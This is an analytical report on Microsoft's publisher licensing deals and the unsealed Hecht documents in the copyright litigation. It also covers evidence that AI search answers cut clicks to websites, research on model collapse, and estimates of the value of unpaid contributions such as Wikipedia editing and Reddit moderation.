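The marketplace is the most ambitious of these. Axios reported in September 2025 that Microsoft was pitching a pilot to a small group of American publishers, with Copilot as the first buyer. Microsoft announced it more widely in February 2026, saying that other AI developers would be able to buy there too and naming Yahoo as an early customer. A publisher lists its content and sets conditions, a developer takes what it needs, and the publisher gets reports on how much it used.

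Microsoft's explanation for the marketplace closely resembled Hecht's complaint that LLMs had no way of passing value down the supply chain. Microsoft said that the web had rested on an unwritten exchange, in which publishers made their work available and search engines sent them readers, and that this exchange didn't carry over well to AI. Less than two years earlier, Suleyman had treated the exchange as still in force.

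The marketplace, however, mainly covers grounding, which means giving an already trained model relevant text when it answers a question. Payment for each use is fairly easy to arrange there, because the system records which articles it fetched. Training leaves no such record, so Microsoft had to agree on a price in advance with Informa and HarperCollins. Of the deals in the table, these two most clearly concern training, and both are for material that crawlers can't easily get from the open web. Microsoft could therefore pay for paywalled text and books while still maintaining that everything else was free.

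The money didn't always reach the people who did the writing, either. Some Taylor & Francis authors complained in 2024 that nobody had consulted them about the Informa deal. A HarperCollins author who agreed got $2,500. None of the news plaintiffs is in the table, and neither are the people who wrote the forum posts, reviews and personal websites that make up much of the web. Hecht's sentence about "all their work" referred to millions of people, most of whom have no publisher to negotiate for them. The deals are a decent start for large publishers in responding to his point about the supply chain, but they do almost nothing about the theft he said millions of people would see.

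The published extracts show Hecht criticizing Microsoft's approach, but they don't show anyone acting on his criticism, so the deals shouldn't be described as Microsoft's answer to him. Microsoft had plenty of other reasons to pay. The Times was suing it, OpenAI had started signing its own agreements with news organizations in 2023, and a chatbot needs current news to answer questions about current events. Hecht's documents may have helped the people who argued for a marketplace, and he may have been one of them, but for now this is a guess.

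### Microsoft's reply in September 2026

Colliander reports that a Microsoft spokesperson said Hecht's comments were one employee's view, not a legal analysis and not the company's position. All three points are probably true but fairly narrow. The spokesperson disputed Hecht's authority, not his facts, and what Hecht wrote about creators' intentions and pay can be right whatever his rank. The point about a single employee is also a weaker reply to the brief as a whole than to Hecht's two phrases, because it doesn't address the policy document, or the unnamed researcher if that was someone else.

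Microsoft couldn't distance itself from Nadella's testimony, because a chief executive speaks for the company, so it defended what he said. It said his testimony was entirely consistent with its position in the case and concerned general principles. That defence is reasonable as far as it goes. Microsoft can accept that people now get answers without visiting the source and still argue that the law allows it, but the publishers will say this change in behaviour is exactly the harm they're suing over.

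OpenAI had not commented by 18 September, according to Colliander. The early coverage of Hecht's remarks relied on Microsoft's spokesperson for a response, so readers got the company's view of how much weight his remarks deserved, but not his own. Hecht is the obvious person to ask for the rest of the "largest theft" sentence. But he has good reasons to keep quiet while his private documents are evidence in a live case against his employer, so silence wouldn't show whether he still holds the view.

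Microsoft's legal position did not change. In its own summary judgment motion, it had asked for a ruling that training the model behind Copilot on books and news was fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. TechSpot notes that the two companies compare the practice to a student reading books. Students don't usually owe authors a fee for what they learn, but someone has normally paid for the books they read.

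On 23 October, five weeks after the unsealing, Microsoft filed a 54-page brief in the related case brought by book authors. The brief concerned OpenAI's downloads from LibGen, a pirate library, and Books3, a collection of pirated books. According to PayAuthors' *Microsoft asks the court to deny the authors summary judgment* (2026), the company argued that OpenAI had downloaded the books for training, a transformative use (one with a new purpose), and that Microsoft itself had not downloaded any.

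## Do AI products destroy the sources they depend on?

Even if Microsoft is right that training on books and news is lawful, it could be bad for business. In the "doom loop" passage, which he probably wrote soon after the Times sued, Hecht warned that Microsoft's approach to content would damage the web and then Microsoft's own models. The first half of the warning has held up fairly well. Good experiments have shown that people visit websites much less when an AI system answers their question. There is very little evidence that models have got worse as a result, and they have improved enormously since he wrote the passage.

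### How the loop would work

A developer trains a model on what people have published, and a chatbot or search engine uses the model to answer questions that readers used to take to the original sites. Fewer people visit those sites, so the owners earn less from advertising and sign up fewer subscribers. Some owners cut staff or close their sites, and less new work appears. The developer then has to train its next model on older or poorer material, and chatbots that search the web find fewer good pages.

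Suppose a site gets a million visits a month from search and earns $20 per thousand visits, or $20,000 a month. If an article costs $200, that income pays for 100 new articles a month. If clicks from search then fall by 90 percent, the income drops to $2,000, which pays for ten. Anyone training a model on the site next year will find a tenth as much new material.

This example assumes that every searcher switches to an AI product. If only three in ten do, and they click 90 percent less often, the site keeps 730,000 visits and $14,600, which is painful but probably survivable. The example also leaves out any other income. A newspaper with loyal subscribers loses much less than a recipe site that depends on search traffic.

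The loop could also slow down by itself if AI answers got noticeably worse, because some people would go back to visiting websites and the owners would earn more again. But that only helps if the sites still exist, and readers can't easily tell when an answer is missing information that nobody wrote down.

A company that expects its AI products to destroy the sources they depend on may still have little reason to stop. When a good source closes, every AI developer loses it, but the developer that answered the reader's question keeps the reader. If Microsoft alone had held back, its competitors could still have used up the same sources.

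### Hecht's Wikipedia experiment

Hecht had studied much the same problem before he joined Microsoft and years before ChatGPT. *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google* (McMahon, Johnson and Hecht, 2017) looked at what happened when Google added direct answers to some questions and "knowledge panels", boxes of facts beside the usual links, to its results page. Of the panels that people in the study saw, 60 percent had content that clearly came from Wikipedia. Someone who found a date of birth in a panel had no need to open the Wikipedia article.

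The researchers built a Chrome extension that secretly changed Google's results. In one condition, it removed the panels and answers that came, or might have come, from Wikipedia. In another, it also removed the ordinary links to Wikipedia. The control condition only added a 300-millisecond delay, to match the delay that the removals caused. Twenty-two people from the university, most of them students, used the extension on their own computers for two to three weeks. The extension picked a condition at random for each search session, and no participant worked out what it was doing.

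Google was much less useful without Wikipedia. Participants clicked on something on 26.1 percent of results pages that had Wikipedia links, but on only 14.0 percent of pages where the extension had removed them. The size of this effect is doubtful, because it was only marginally significant once the researchers allowed for differences between participants. Wikipedia depended on Google even more, since 84.5 percent of the 298 visits to it came through Google.

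The first study was too small to show whether the panels took readers from Wikipedia. For a second study, the researchers paid 224 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to look up answers to a set of questions. These people went on to Wikipedia after 20.5 percent of searches with the panels hidden and 11.1 percent with them visible, a drop of almost half. With the panels visible, 52 percent of responses named Google as the source of the information, compared with 9 percent without them.

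Losing visits is dangerous for Wikipedia because it recruits editors and raises most of its money on its own pages. McMahon and colleagues described a possible "death spiral", in which fewer visitors lead to fewer editors and donations, then to poorer articles, and then to poorer material for Google. They took the idea from earlier writers, including Dario Taraborelli, head of research at the foundation that runs Wikipedia, who called it the "paradox of reuse". The process is essentially the same as the doom loop, except that volunteers rather than newspapers produce the material.

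However, the experiment tested only the first step. It did not measure whether fewer visits led to fewer edits. Wikipedia hasn't collapsed in the years since, so any death spiral is a slow one. The site still gets more than 130 billion page views a year (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*).

The 2017 paper was also more hopeful than the Microsoft document. The researchers thought Wikipedia could use its value to Google to bargain for changes, and they suggested putting edit and donation buttons in the panels.

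### What Microsoft's figures compare

By the time of the lawsuit, Microsoft had compared the click-through rate (the share of people shown a link who follow it) for each publisher's sites in ordinary Bing search and in Bing Chat, now Copilot. Rijo (2026) reports the results from the unsealed brief in *Microsoft measured Copilot cutting publisher clicks by up to 94%*.

| Publisher | How much lower the click-through rate was in Bing Chat |
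|---|---|
| The New York Times | 87 to 93 percent |
| Daily News group | 83 to 91 percent |
| Ziff Davis | 51 to 94 percent |

The 94 percent in the headlines is the largest gap for any of these sites. At another Ziff Davis site, the gap was 51 percent.

None of these figures measures a fall over time. Koebler wrote that clicks to news sites "fully cratered", dropping by more than 90 percent on Bing, which sounds as if the Times lost nine-tenths of its readers from Bing. That would follow only if everyone had moved from the search engine to the chatbot. *Court Filing Quotes OpenAI Engineer* (Southern, 2026) is more accurate, describing lower click rates in Bing Chat than in search.

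People probably also use the two products for different things. Someone who wants to read a particular article is likely to type its title into a search engine, and someone who just wants a fact may prefer the chatbot. Part of the gap would exist even if the chatbot never discouraged a click, although this difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap of around 90 percent.

How much harm this does to publishers depends on how many people switch. In a Microsoft survey that the publishers cite, 37.2 percent of Copilot users said they would otherwise have used ordinary web search. Taken at face value, most of them weren't replacing a search, but more than a third were, which is still a large share. The publishers also cite a finding that 36 percent of Times subscribers who get news from ChatGPT no longer need the Times for news. (They were evidently still subscribing.)

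The brief also compares how many pages a company collects with how many readers it sends back. According to data from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, OpenAI's crawler collected 1,500 pages for every visitor that OpenAI sent to a site. Google collected about two pages per visitor in 2015, and that had risen to 18 by June 2025. Google's ratio is still far lower than OpenAI's, but publishers get many more of their readers from Google.

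### Google's AI summaries

Google has about 90 percent of the world's search market, so what it does affects most websites much more than Bing Chat does. In May 2024 it began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are model-written summaries near the top of the results. The best evidence on their effect comes from *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), which used almost the same method as Hecht's team. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 American adults, who installed a Chrome extension for two weeks in early 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed the overviews and moved the other results up.

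*No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) reports that people clicked through to ordinary websites about 40 percent less often when an overview appeared, with 0.37 clicks per search compared with 0.62 without one. With an overview, 73 percent of searches ended without a click, compared with 54 percent without one. The two groups clicked at about the same rate on searches that didn't trigger an overview, which is a good sign that the overviews caused the difference.

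Agarwal and Sen found no sign that AI search sends websites better visitors, although Google's main reply has been that it sends fewer but better ones. Visitors stayed on the sites for about as long, and left straight away about as often, whether or not they had seen overviews. Links inside the overviews supplied only about 8 percent of clicks. People whose overviews had disappeared didn't rate their searches any worse, so it is hard to argue that users got a much better product in return for publishers' losses.

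Because this was a randomised experiment, it is stronger evidence than Microsoft's comparison, in which users chose the product themselves. Its results fit an earlier Pew Research Center study, which found in 2025 that people clicked an ordinary link on 8 percent of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. But the experiment's participants were paid volunteers using desktop computers, and two weeks is too short to show whether people change their habits.

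About 41 percent of searches in the experiment triggered an overview. If those searches would otherwise have produced as many clicks per search as the rest, a 40 percent cut in their clicks would reduce total clicks by about 16 percent. The site in the example would then earn about $16,700 a month instead of $20,000. That loss of about $3,300 is significant, but much smaller than the $18,000 loss in the version where everyone switches.

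Individual sites can also do much better than average. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, describes a site that opted out of Google's AI features to see what it would lose. The 21 percent estimate probably overstates how much the features helped the site, because its regular listings may have got more clicks after it opted out.

When Google News shut down in Spain, traffic to Spanish publishers fell, even though many publishers had complained that the service, which collects headlines from other sites, was taking their readers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan discuss research on the shutdown and explain that it may not apply to AI overviews, because an overview often gives people the answer, while a headline gives them a reason to click.

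### Wikipedia and news sites

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also measured how the overviews affected search visits to Wikipedia. They couldn't hide the overviews from users, so they compared about half a million English articles with the German versions of the same articles, and a similar number with the French versions. Google introduced overviews in the United States in 2024 but not until 2025 in the European Union, where most readers of German and French Wikipedia live. Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45 percent relative to the German ones and 4.82 percent relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month.

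The comparison with other languages makes a big difference. Between early 2024 and the rest of that year, average search traffic to the English articles fell by about 16 percent, but traffic to the German versions fell by 11 percent without any overviews. Something else, perhaps the time of year, caused most of the drop. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the overviews look three times as harmful as they were. (*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a figure of about 15 percent for English Wikipedia, probably from an earlier draft of the same study.)

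But the 5 percent drop is an average that includes many people who never saw an overview. Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole effect came from American readers, they cut their visits by about 12 or 13 percent.

Figures for news sites are more alarming but harder to interpret. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* cites data from Chartbeat, which measures web traffic for publishers, showing that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33 percent in the year to November 2025. Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge* quotes Nic Newman, who wrote the report containing these data, as warning that "it is not clear how much of this is down to AI overviews".

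The size of the fall also depends on the starting date. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, reports that traffic fell by only 21 percent from May 2023. If both figures cover the same sites, traffic from Google must have risen by about 18 percent before it fell by a third, so it was unusually high in November 2024. The American presidential election that month probably isn't the main explanation, because Chartbeat's figures also show a 34 percent fall from December 2024 to December 2025.

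Small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Over two years, visits from search fell by 60 percent for publishers with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views, 47 percent for medium-sized ones and 22 percent for large ones, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Chatbots haven't replaced those visits. Visits from ChatGPT more than tripled in 2025, but all chatbots together still supplied less than 1 percent of the page views that publishers got from other sites and services.

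The same data also provide the best reason not to panic. Total weekly page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, which Axios considers normal for a year without big elections. More readers came directly or through email and apps. Advertisers pay for a page view however the reader arrived, so the average publisher probably lost much less income than the search figures suggest.

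These studies measure visits, and researchers then infer the effect on income. That inference is reasonable for a site that earns its money from advertising and gets most of its readers from search. It is less reliable for the Times, which has millions of subscribers, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* goes too far in treating lost traffic as if it translated directly into lost revenue. The loss of visits is well established and some loss of income almost certainly follows, but the size of the income loss varies a lot between publishers.

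### Are people writing less?

The loop continues only if people publish less because they have fewer readers. The clearest case is Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions for free. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less helpful. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 percent relative to these sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. The quality of posts didn't change noticeably, so people weren't just leaving out the easy questions.

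This finding is closer to Hecht's worry than any click-through rate, because AI developers had used Stack Overflow's questions and answers as training data. Programmers stopped asking in public because they could ask a chatbot in private, and the chatbot's answers never became web pages that others could learn from. Money had little to do with this, since nobody was paying the people who answered on Stack Overflow.

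Other communities have held up better. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study that found more comments, and more people commenting, in Reddit communities exposed to AI Overviews, possibly because Google's summaries link to Reddit so often. They also describe research on Wikipedia, where articles that closely resembled ChatGPT's output lost more readers than others, but the evidence of reduced editing was weaker. People who edit an encyclopedia or argue on Reddit do it partly for the company and out of interest in the subject, and a chatbot doesn't replace that as easily as it replaces an answer about a programming error.

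For news, this step is the hardest to test because newspapers were shrinking long before ChatGPT. Weekday circulation of American dailies fell from 55.8 million in 2000 to 24.2 million in 2020, according to Brookings' *Connecting the dots* (2024), which attributes the decline mostly to the web. When a local paper closes in 2026, lost search traffic may be the final cause, but the paper was probably in trouble already. Nobody seems to have worked out how many articles have gone unwritten because of AI products.

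### Are the models getting worse?

The Microsoft document also predicted that the loop would "hurt the performance of our models". So far, this looks wrong. The best models of 2026 are far better than those of 2023 at mathematics, programming and most other tasks, even though publishers lost a lot of search traffic in between. The models might have improved even more with a healthier web, but there is no good way to check.

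When a magazine closes, AI developers keep the articles they have already copied. Most of what a model learns from text, such as grammar, reasoning and how to write a polite email, doesn't go out of date quickly, so developers can train on the same archive for years. The closure only reduces the supply of new material.

Developers can also use a model to make training data, as Microsoft's own researchers did early on. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar and colleagues (2023) trained a small programming model on selected code from the web and textbook-style lessons produced by an OpenAI model. It performed about as well as some much larger systems. But the OpenAI model had learned from human writing, so this method still depends on people's work, though it gets more out of it.

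Training on a model's output can also make the next model worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on text written by an earlier version, then repeated the process with each new model's text. After several rounds, the output was repetitive nonsense. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in each round, though the study is often cited as proof that training on AI output will ruin AI. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that adding synthetic text to the original data, instead of replacing it, avoided the collapse. Since developers have no reason to throw away their human text, Shumailov's experiment is weak evidence for the doom loop.

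Reinforcement learning further reduces the need for new writing. In this method, a model attempts a problem many times, and a program adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to raise a model's score on a hard high-school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, without giving the model worked solutions to copy (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). But the model had already been trained on trillions of words of ordinary text, and the method works best where a program can check the answer.

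None of these techniques can discover what happened at last night's council meeting, what is wrong with a new product, or whether a local bus route has changed. Somebody has to find out first-hand or ask a person who did. If Hecht's prediction comes true, it will probably be for questions like these, where a chatbot would give a thin or outdated answer because nobody had published a better one. A mathematics test wouldn't detect that, and there seems to be no good study that measures it. Agarwal and Sen suggest, only as a conjecture, that answers could get worse because good publishers might refuse to let AI companies use their work. That is a different cause, since it could happen even if the publishers were doing well.

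AI companies can pay for this kind of reporting, as Microsoft and others have begun to do. Brookings lists reported payments from OpenAI of $250 million over five years to News Corp and $25 million to $30 million over three years to Axel Springer. Licence fees can replace lost advertising money, but they don't bring back the readers who might have subscribed, and they leave the publisher dependent on the company that drew those readers away.

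## How much value did his research trace to people's unpaid contributions?

Hecht was trying to value unpaid contributions years before AI companies began paying licence fees. The sums he and his colleagues arrived at are small. They credited Wikipedia with at most about $181,000 a year of Stack Overflow's income, and valued a year's work by Reddit's volunteer moderators at $3.4 million. Their studies of search engines show a much heavier dependence on volunteers but don't put a price on it. Other researchers have since produced much larger estimates for LLM training data, of more than $10 billion for the text behind a single model.

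The numbers differ so much partly because "value" can mean several things. Suppose a volunteer spends ten hours writing a guide to repairing an old washing machine, for a website that already has another guide just as good. If value means the cost of hiring someone to write the guide at $20 an hour, it is worth $200. If value means the income from the ads beside it, and those ads earn $3,000, it is worth $3,000. If value means what the website would lose by deleting it, it is worth almost nothing.

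Hecht's 2017 experiment measured what a product loses without unpaid contributions by removing Wikipedia from Google's results and counting the clicks. His later studies also used the other two measures.

### Wikipedia's value to Reddit and Stack Overflow

People on Reddit and Stack Overflow often link to Wikipedia. In *Examining Wikipedia With a Broader Lens*, Vincent, Johnson and Hecht (2018) asked how much those links are worth to the two sites. They sampled about a million Reddit posts from 2016 and about a million Stack Overflow posts from 2008 to 2017, and added about 40,000 more posts with Wikipedia links.

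Nobody can observe Reddit without Wikipedia, so the researchers estimated what Reddit would lose under different assumptions. In the most damaging case, a post with a Wikipedia link would never have existed. In a milder case, the same post would exist without the link. In the mildest, the writer would link to another site, so Reddit would lose only the value Wikipedia adds over that site.

People who link to Wikipedia may write better posts anyway. To account for this in the milder cases, the researchers estimated how likely each post was to contain a Wikipedia link, using its length, its timing, the writer's reputation and similar features. They then compared posts with similar probabilities.

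Only 0.13 percent of Reddit posts had a Wikipedia link, but a link added between 108 and 151 points to a post's score (upvotes minus downvotes), compared with an average score of about 30. On Stack Overflow, answers with Wikipedia links scored at least twice the average.

To turn popularity into money, the researchers estimated advertising income. They credited Wikipedia with 64 million to 234 million page views on Stack Overflow over nine years. They assumed two ads per page at $0.00466 each, the lowest listed price, and took off a quarter for people who block ads. Each view was then worth about 0.7 cents, and Wikipedia's contribution came to between $49,700 and $180,900 a year. For Reddit, they got $114,500 to $124,200 in 2016, out of about $19 million in ad revenue. (Reddit's range looks too narrow. The points differ by 40 percent between the mildest and most damaging cases, and the researchers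 assumed that income follows points.)

Hecht and his coauthors put the total at about $1.7 million and called it conservative. Their ad prices are conservative, but the total matches the top of both ranges, which assumes that every post with a Wikipedia link would disappear. The bottom of the ranges gives about $560,000.

The study's main weakness is that matching can't remove every difference between posts. A surprising fact may attract both votes and a Wikipedia link, and comparing posts of similar length wouldn't reveal that.

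Wikipedia got very little in return. It gained no more new editors in the week after a link appeared than in the week before, and only one Reddit community, Today I Learned, clearly sent it more readers. The researchers checked 100 of the Reddit posts and found that 79 quoted or summarised the Wikipedia article, so many people had no need to open it.

### How much search engines rely on Wikipedia

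In *Measuring the Importance of User-Generated Content to Search Engines*, Vincent, Johnson and colleagues (2019) counted how often Google shows Wikipedia, which the 2017 experiment hadn't measured. Their software ran six types of query, with 10 to 20 queries of each type, from 40 simulated locations across the United States, and recorded the first page of results.

| Type of query | Pages with a Wikipedia link | Pages with one in the top three results |
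|---|---|---|
| Controversial topics | 90 percent | 51 percent |
| Trending | 81 percent | 50 percent |
| Most popular | 77 percent | 28 percent |
| Medical | 45 percent | 15 percent |
| Insurance | 29 percent | 8 percent |
| Loans | 25 percent | 0 percent |

Overall, Wikipedia appeared in Google's results more often than any other website. But it matters least for queries about insurance and loans, which the researchers had chosen because advertisers pay so much to appear beside them, up to $514 for a single click. A calculation based on ad income would probably make Wikipedia look less valuable to Google than this count does, though people might not bring their insurance questions to Google if it weren't useful for other searches.

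The researchers also expected to find many social media posts by ordinary people, but found few. Of 345 different social media results, 95 percent failed their test for content made by ordinary users, and 73 percent came from official company accounts. Most of the value Google got from unpaid writers therefore came from Wikipedia's editors. Vincent and colleagues wondered whether those editors were "some of the most important and underpaid employees of search companies", but pointed out that most editors benefit heavily from using Google.

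The main limitation is the choice of queries, since anyone could pick a set for which Wikipedia never appears. In *A Deeper Investigation of the Importance of Wikipedia Links*, Vincent and Hecht (2020) used a larger set of 432 queries and added Bing, DuckDuckGo and mobile phones. Hecht was by then working for Microsoft, so he was studying his employer's search engine. On desktop computers, Wikipedia appeared on about 80 percent of Bing's results pages for common queries and 72 percent for trending ones, similar to its rates on Google.

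For common Google queries, a Wikipedia link was visible without scrolling on 80 percent of desktop pages but only 2 percent of phone pages. Most of the desktop links were in the knowledge panel at the side, which phones have no room for.

The common queries also make Wikipedia look more useful than it probably was. The top two were "facebook" and "youtube", and someone who types "facebook" usually wants to go to Facebook. Trending queries are a better test because people who enter them generally want information. For those, Wikipedia was visible without scrolling on 54 percent of Google's desktop pages and 23 percent of its phone pages. Volunteers still helped a lot, but neither study measured what Google or Bing would lose without their work.

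### From moderators' hours to dollars

Thousands of volunteers keep Reddit usable by removing posts, banning people and enforcing each community's rules. In *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (2022), Li, Hecht and Chancellor estimated what Reddit would have to pay for this work.

The researchers collected private moderation logs from 126 communities, covering more than 800,000 actions by over 900 moderators. The logs show when a moderator finished an action but not when they started it, so the researchers estimated its duration as the time since that moderator's previous action, provided the gap was no longer than 60 seconds. For isolated actions, they used the moderator's median time for the same kind of task.

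Next, they looked for public signs of how long a moderator spends moderating, such as how often the moderator posts comments marked as official. They built a statistical model from 378 active moderators and applied it to all 21,522 on the site. From this, they estimated that moderators worked a total of 466 hours a day in 2020, or 170,090 hours a year.

To choose a wage, the researchers looked up what professional moderators were asking on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. The median among those based in the United States was $20 an hour, and 170,090 hours at $20 is $3.4 million. A different wage changes the answer a great deal:

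| Hourly wage | Where it comes from | Value per year | Share of Reddit's 2019 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | Upwork median, Philippines | $1.0 million | 0.8 percent |
| $7.25 | US federal minimum wage | $1.2 million | 1.0 percent |
| $10 | Upwork median, worldwide | $1.7 million | 1.4 percent |
| $20 | Upwork median, United States | $3.4 million | 2.8 percent |
| $26 | Upwork mean, United States | $4.4 million | 3.7 percent |

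The $20 figure is based on only 31 people's asking prices. The hours are also uncertain, and a second method gave a range of 359 to 611 a day. Depending on which hours and which wage in the table are used, the total ranges from about $0.8 million to about $5.8 million a year.

The study's main weakness is that its estimate of hours is almost certainly too low. It works out to 78 seconds a day for each active moderator. The logs leave out answering messages, discussing difficult cases and writing moderation software, which could easily take longer than the logged actions. The sample also wasn't random, because the communities had either agreed to share their logs or already published them.

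*The Gray Area* (2026), a paper on disagreements between moderators, still cites $3.4 million as a minimum. The hours behind that figure are a minimum, but the dollar amount isn't, because a company could hire people in the Philippines to work the same hours for $1 million. A wage bill also doesn't measure what Reddit would lose if the moderators left, which is presumably far more, since few people would keep visiting a site full of spam.

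Li and colleagues also wrote that GPT-3 depended on text by Wikipedia editors and Reddit users, and that GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product, was built on code that volunteers had published on GitHub. The paper, which Hecht co-wrote, came out about six months before programmers sued over Copilot.

### What is an LLM's training data worth?

Researchers have since valued training data by what it would cost to buy and by how much worse a model performs without it. They seem to have used the income it generates much less often, probably because subscribers pay for a model trained on all the text together, and their payments don't show which text earned the money.

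Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, used essentially the same method as the Reddit study. They estimated the cost of paying people to write the training data of 64 language models from scratch, assuming that a person writes 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about a fifth of a cent per word, or $150 for a 70,000-word novel. Even at those rates, the text would cost at least ten times as much as training the model, and about 300 times as much for GPT-4. For many recent models, it would cost more than $10 billion. At the $20 an hour that Hecht's team used for moderators, $10 billion would become $52 billion.

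Kandpal and Raffel meant their estimate to be low, and their assumptions about wages and writing speed certainly lower it. By their formula, their own paper would have taken about two hours to write, and they admit in a footnote that it took considerably longer. But they also assume that a developer would pay for as many words as it now takes for free. A developer that had to pay for each word would surely buy far fewer and choose them more carefully.

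*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) also explains that text, unlike most things companies buy, is still available to others after one company uses it. If ten developers train on the same article, this method charges each of them the full cost of writing it. The $10 billion is a reasonable rough measure of how much work went into the text, though unpaid work isn't necessarily stolen, and the figure is a poor guide to what anyone would pay for the text.

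Measuring what a model loses when data is removed can give almost the opposite answer. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained small models on a collection of educational web pages, with and without sites whose owners had told AI crawlers to stay away. Removing those sites cut the text by 8 percent, but the average score on ten general tests rose from 42.5 to 42.8 percent. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6 percent. They did find a loss in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

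The experiment is weaker evidence against the news publishers' claim to be valuable than it first appears. The models were so small that all of them scored about 20 percent on one test with five possible answers to each question. Guessing would give the same score, so that test can't show that a model has lost anything. Other sites had also republished many of the articles, so the models still trained on a good deal of the publishers' reporting. Leaving out the sites that blocked crawlers reduced the share of documents with a long passage matching The New York Times only from 0.354 to 0.267 percent.

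Books may matter more. *Stacked from One* (2026) reports that models predicted text less accurately when their further training left out Books3, the collection of pirated books. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) asked models to fill in missing names from 12,916 books and found that the models did better on books in Books3, especially the less popular ones. Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects that this is a very narrow definition of performance. He has a point, because a model that remembers a minor character's name has learned something from the book, but the book may not have made it much more useful.

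Removing a single work from a model's training data usually makes too little difference to notice. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) says the value of adding one work to a huge collection is often close to zero. That can be true of every work in the collection even though the model would be useless if all of them were removed, so adding up the individual losses badly understates the value of the whole collection.

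A fairer method, called the Shapley value, averages what each contributor adds to every possible group of the others. But it requires training a model for each group. With ten contributors there are 1,024 possible groups, and with 30, more than a billion.

Licence prices avoid this calculation because they are what buyers have agreed to pay, but they depend heavily on the seller. Microsoft's $5,000 fee for a HarperCollins book is about 33 times what Kandpal and Raffel allow for writing a novel. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list music at €0.30 to €2 a track and video at $1 to $4 a minute. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year, roughly 18 times the $3.4 million estimate for a year of moderators' work. The two figures measure different things, since Reddit's users wrote most of what Google is buying, but Reddit pays neither its users nor its moderators.

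Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 public data deals in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*. Most disclosed no price, and the rest totalled about $677 million. Only six mentioned sharing revenue with the people who produced the material. Reddit had made $203 million in licensing deals by early 2024 and passed none of it on to its volunteers. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found a somewhat better record among 24 major deals, seven of which paid the original creators. Journalists at the French newspaper Le Monde get 25 percent of the licence revenue because their unions had enough power to insist on it.

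## What did he propose that data producers could do?

Hecht and his colleagues proposed that data producers should act together against technology companies by withholding their data, spoiling it, or giving it to a competitor. They published these ideas between 2019 and 2023, before the "doom loop" passage. In their simulations, giving data to a small rival worked much better than withholding it from a large company. Neither tactic seems likely to work well against LLM developers, because they already have so much text. Website owners have a better chance with new material, and some now block access to it or charge for it.

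Hecht shares the credit with several people, especially Nicholas Vincent, then a doctoral student at Northwestern. Hecht and the computer scientist Stevie Chancellor supervised Vincent and two other students, Hanlin Li and Nicole Tilly, on the main framework, according to the University of Minnesota's *New research introduces the concept of ‘data leverage’* (2021).

### Data as labor

The underlying idea came from Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018). Companies in the digital economy usually treat data as capital that they create by observing willing users. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* argued that this ignores the users' part in making it. If companies treated data at least partly as labor, people would have more reason to produce it and would get more of the gains. But the big companies have little reason to do so, because they are close to being the only buyers and already get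 the data free. The paper therefore suggested more competition, regulation, or a "data labor movement".

Two of its five authors were Lanier and Weyl, whose "data dignity" proposal is closely related. Hecht wasn't an author, so he can't take credit for the idea that data is labor, but his group tried to work out what people could do with it.

*The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023), which Hecht co-wrote, defines data labor as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation". An activity can count whether or not people are paid for it or know that they are producing data. Labeling images for a few cents each is data labor, and so is clicking on a search result. A salaried Times reporter who writes an article is also doing data labor if a developer trains on it, even though the newspaper has already paid for the work.

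This definition is too broad to help much in deciding who should do what, so the paper compares types of data labor on six dimensions. Most of these affect how much power people have over the companies using their data.

### The six dimensions

People can't withhold work if they don't know that a company is recording it. Li and colleagues call this knowledge "legibility". A novelist who posts a chapter online knows that other people can read and copy it, but someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter may not realise that the operator can keep the conversation and train on it.

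End-use awareness means knowing what the company will do with the record. Someone who answered gardening questions on a forum in 2012 could see that the site saved the answers, but couldn't have foreseen ChatGPT. According to the paper, new technology can reduce people's awareness of how work they did years earlier is used. Hecht made much the same point inside Microsoft when he wrote that almost nobody intended their content for this use.

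The collaboration requirement describes whether people produce the data together. Reddit users already talk to each other, so they can organize a protest fairly easily, but anyone who leaves alone loses the community. Someone who writes product reviews alone can stop without losing a community, but other reviewers probably won't join in.

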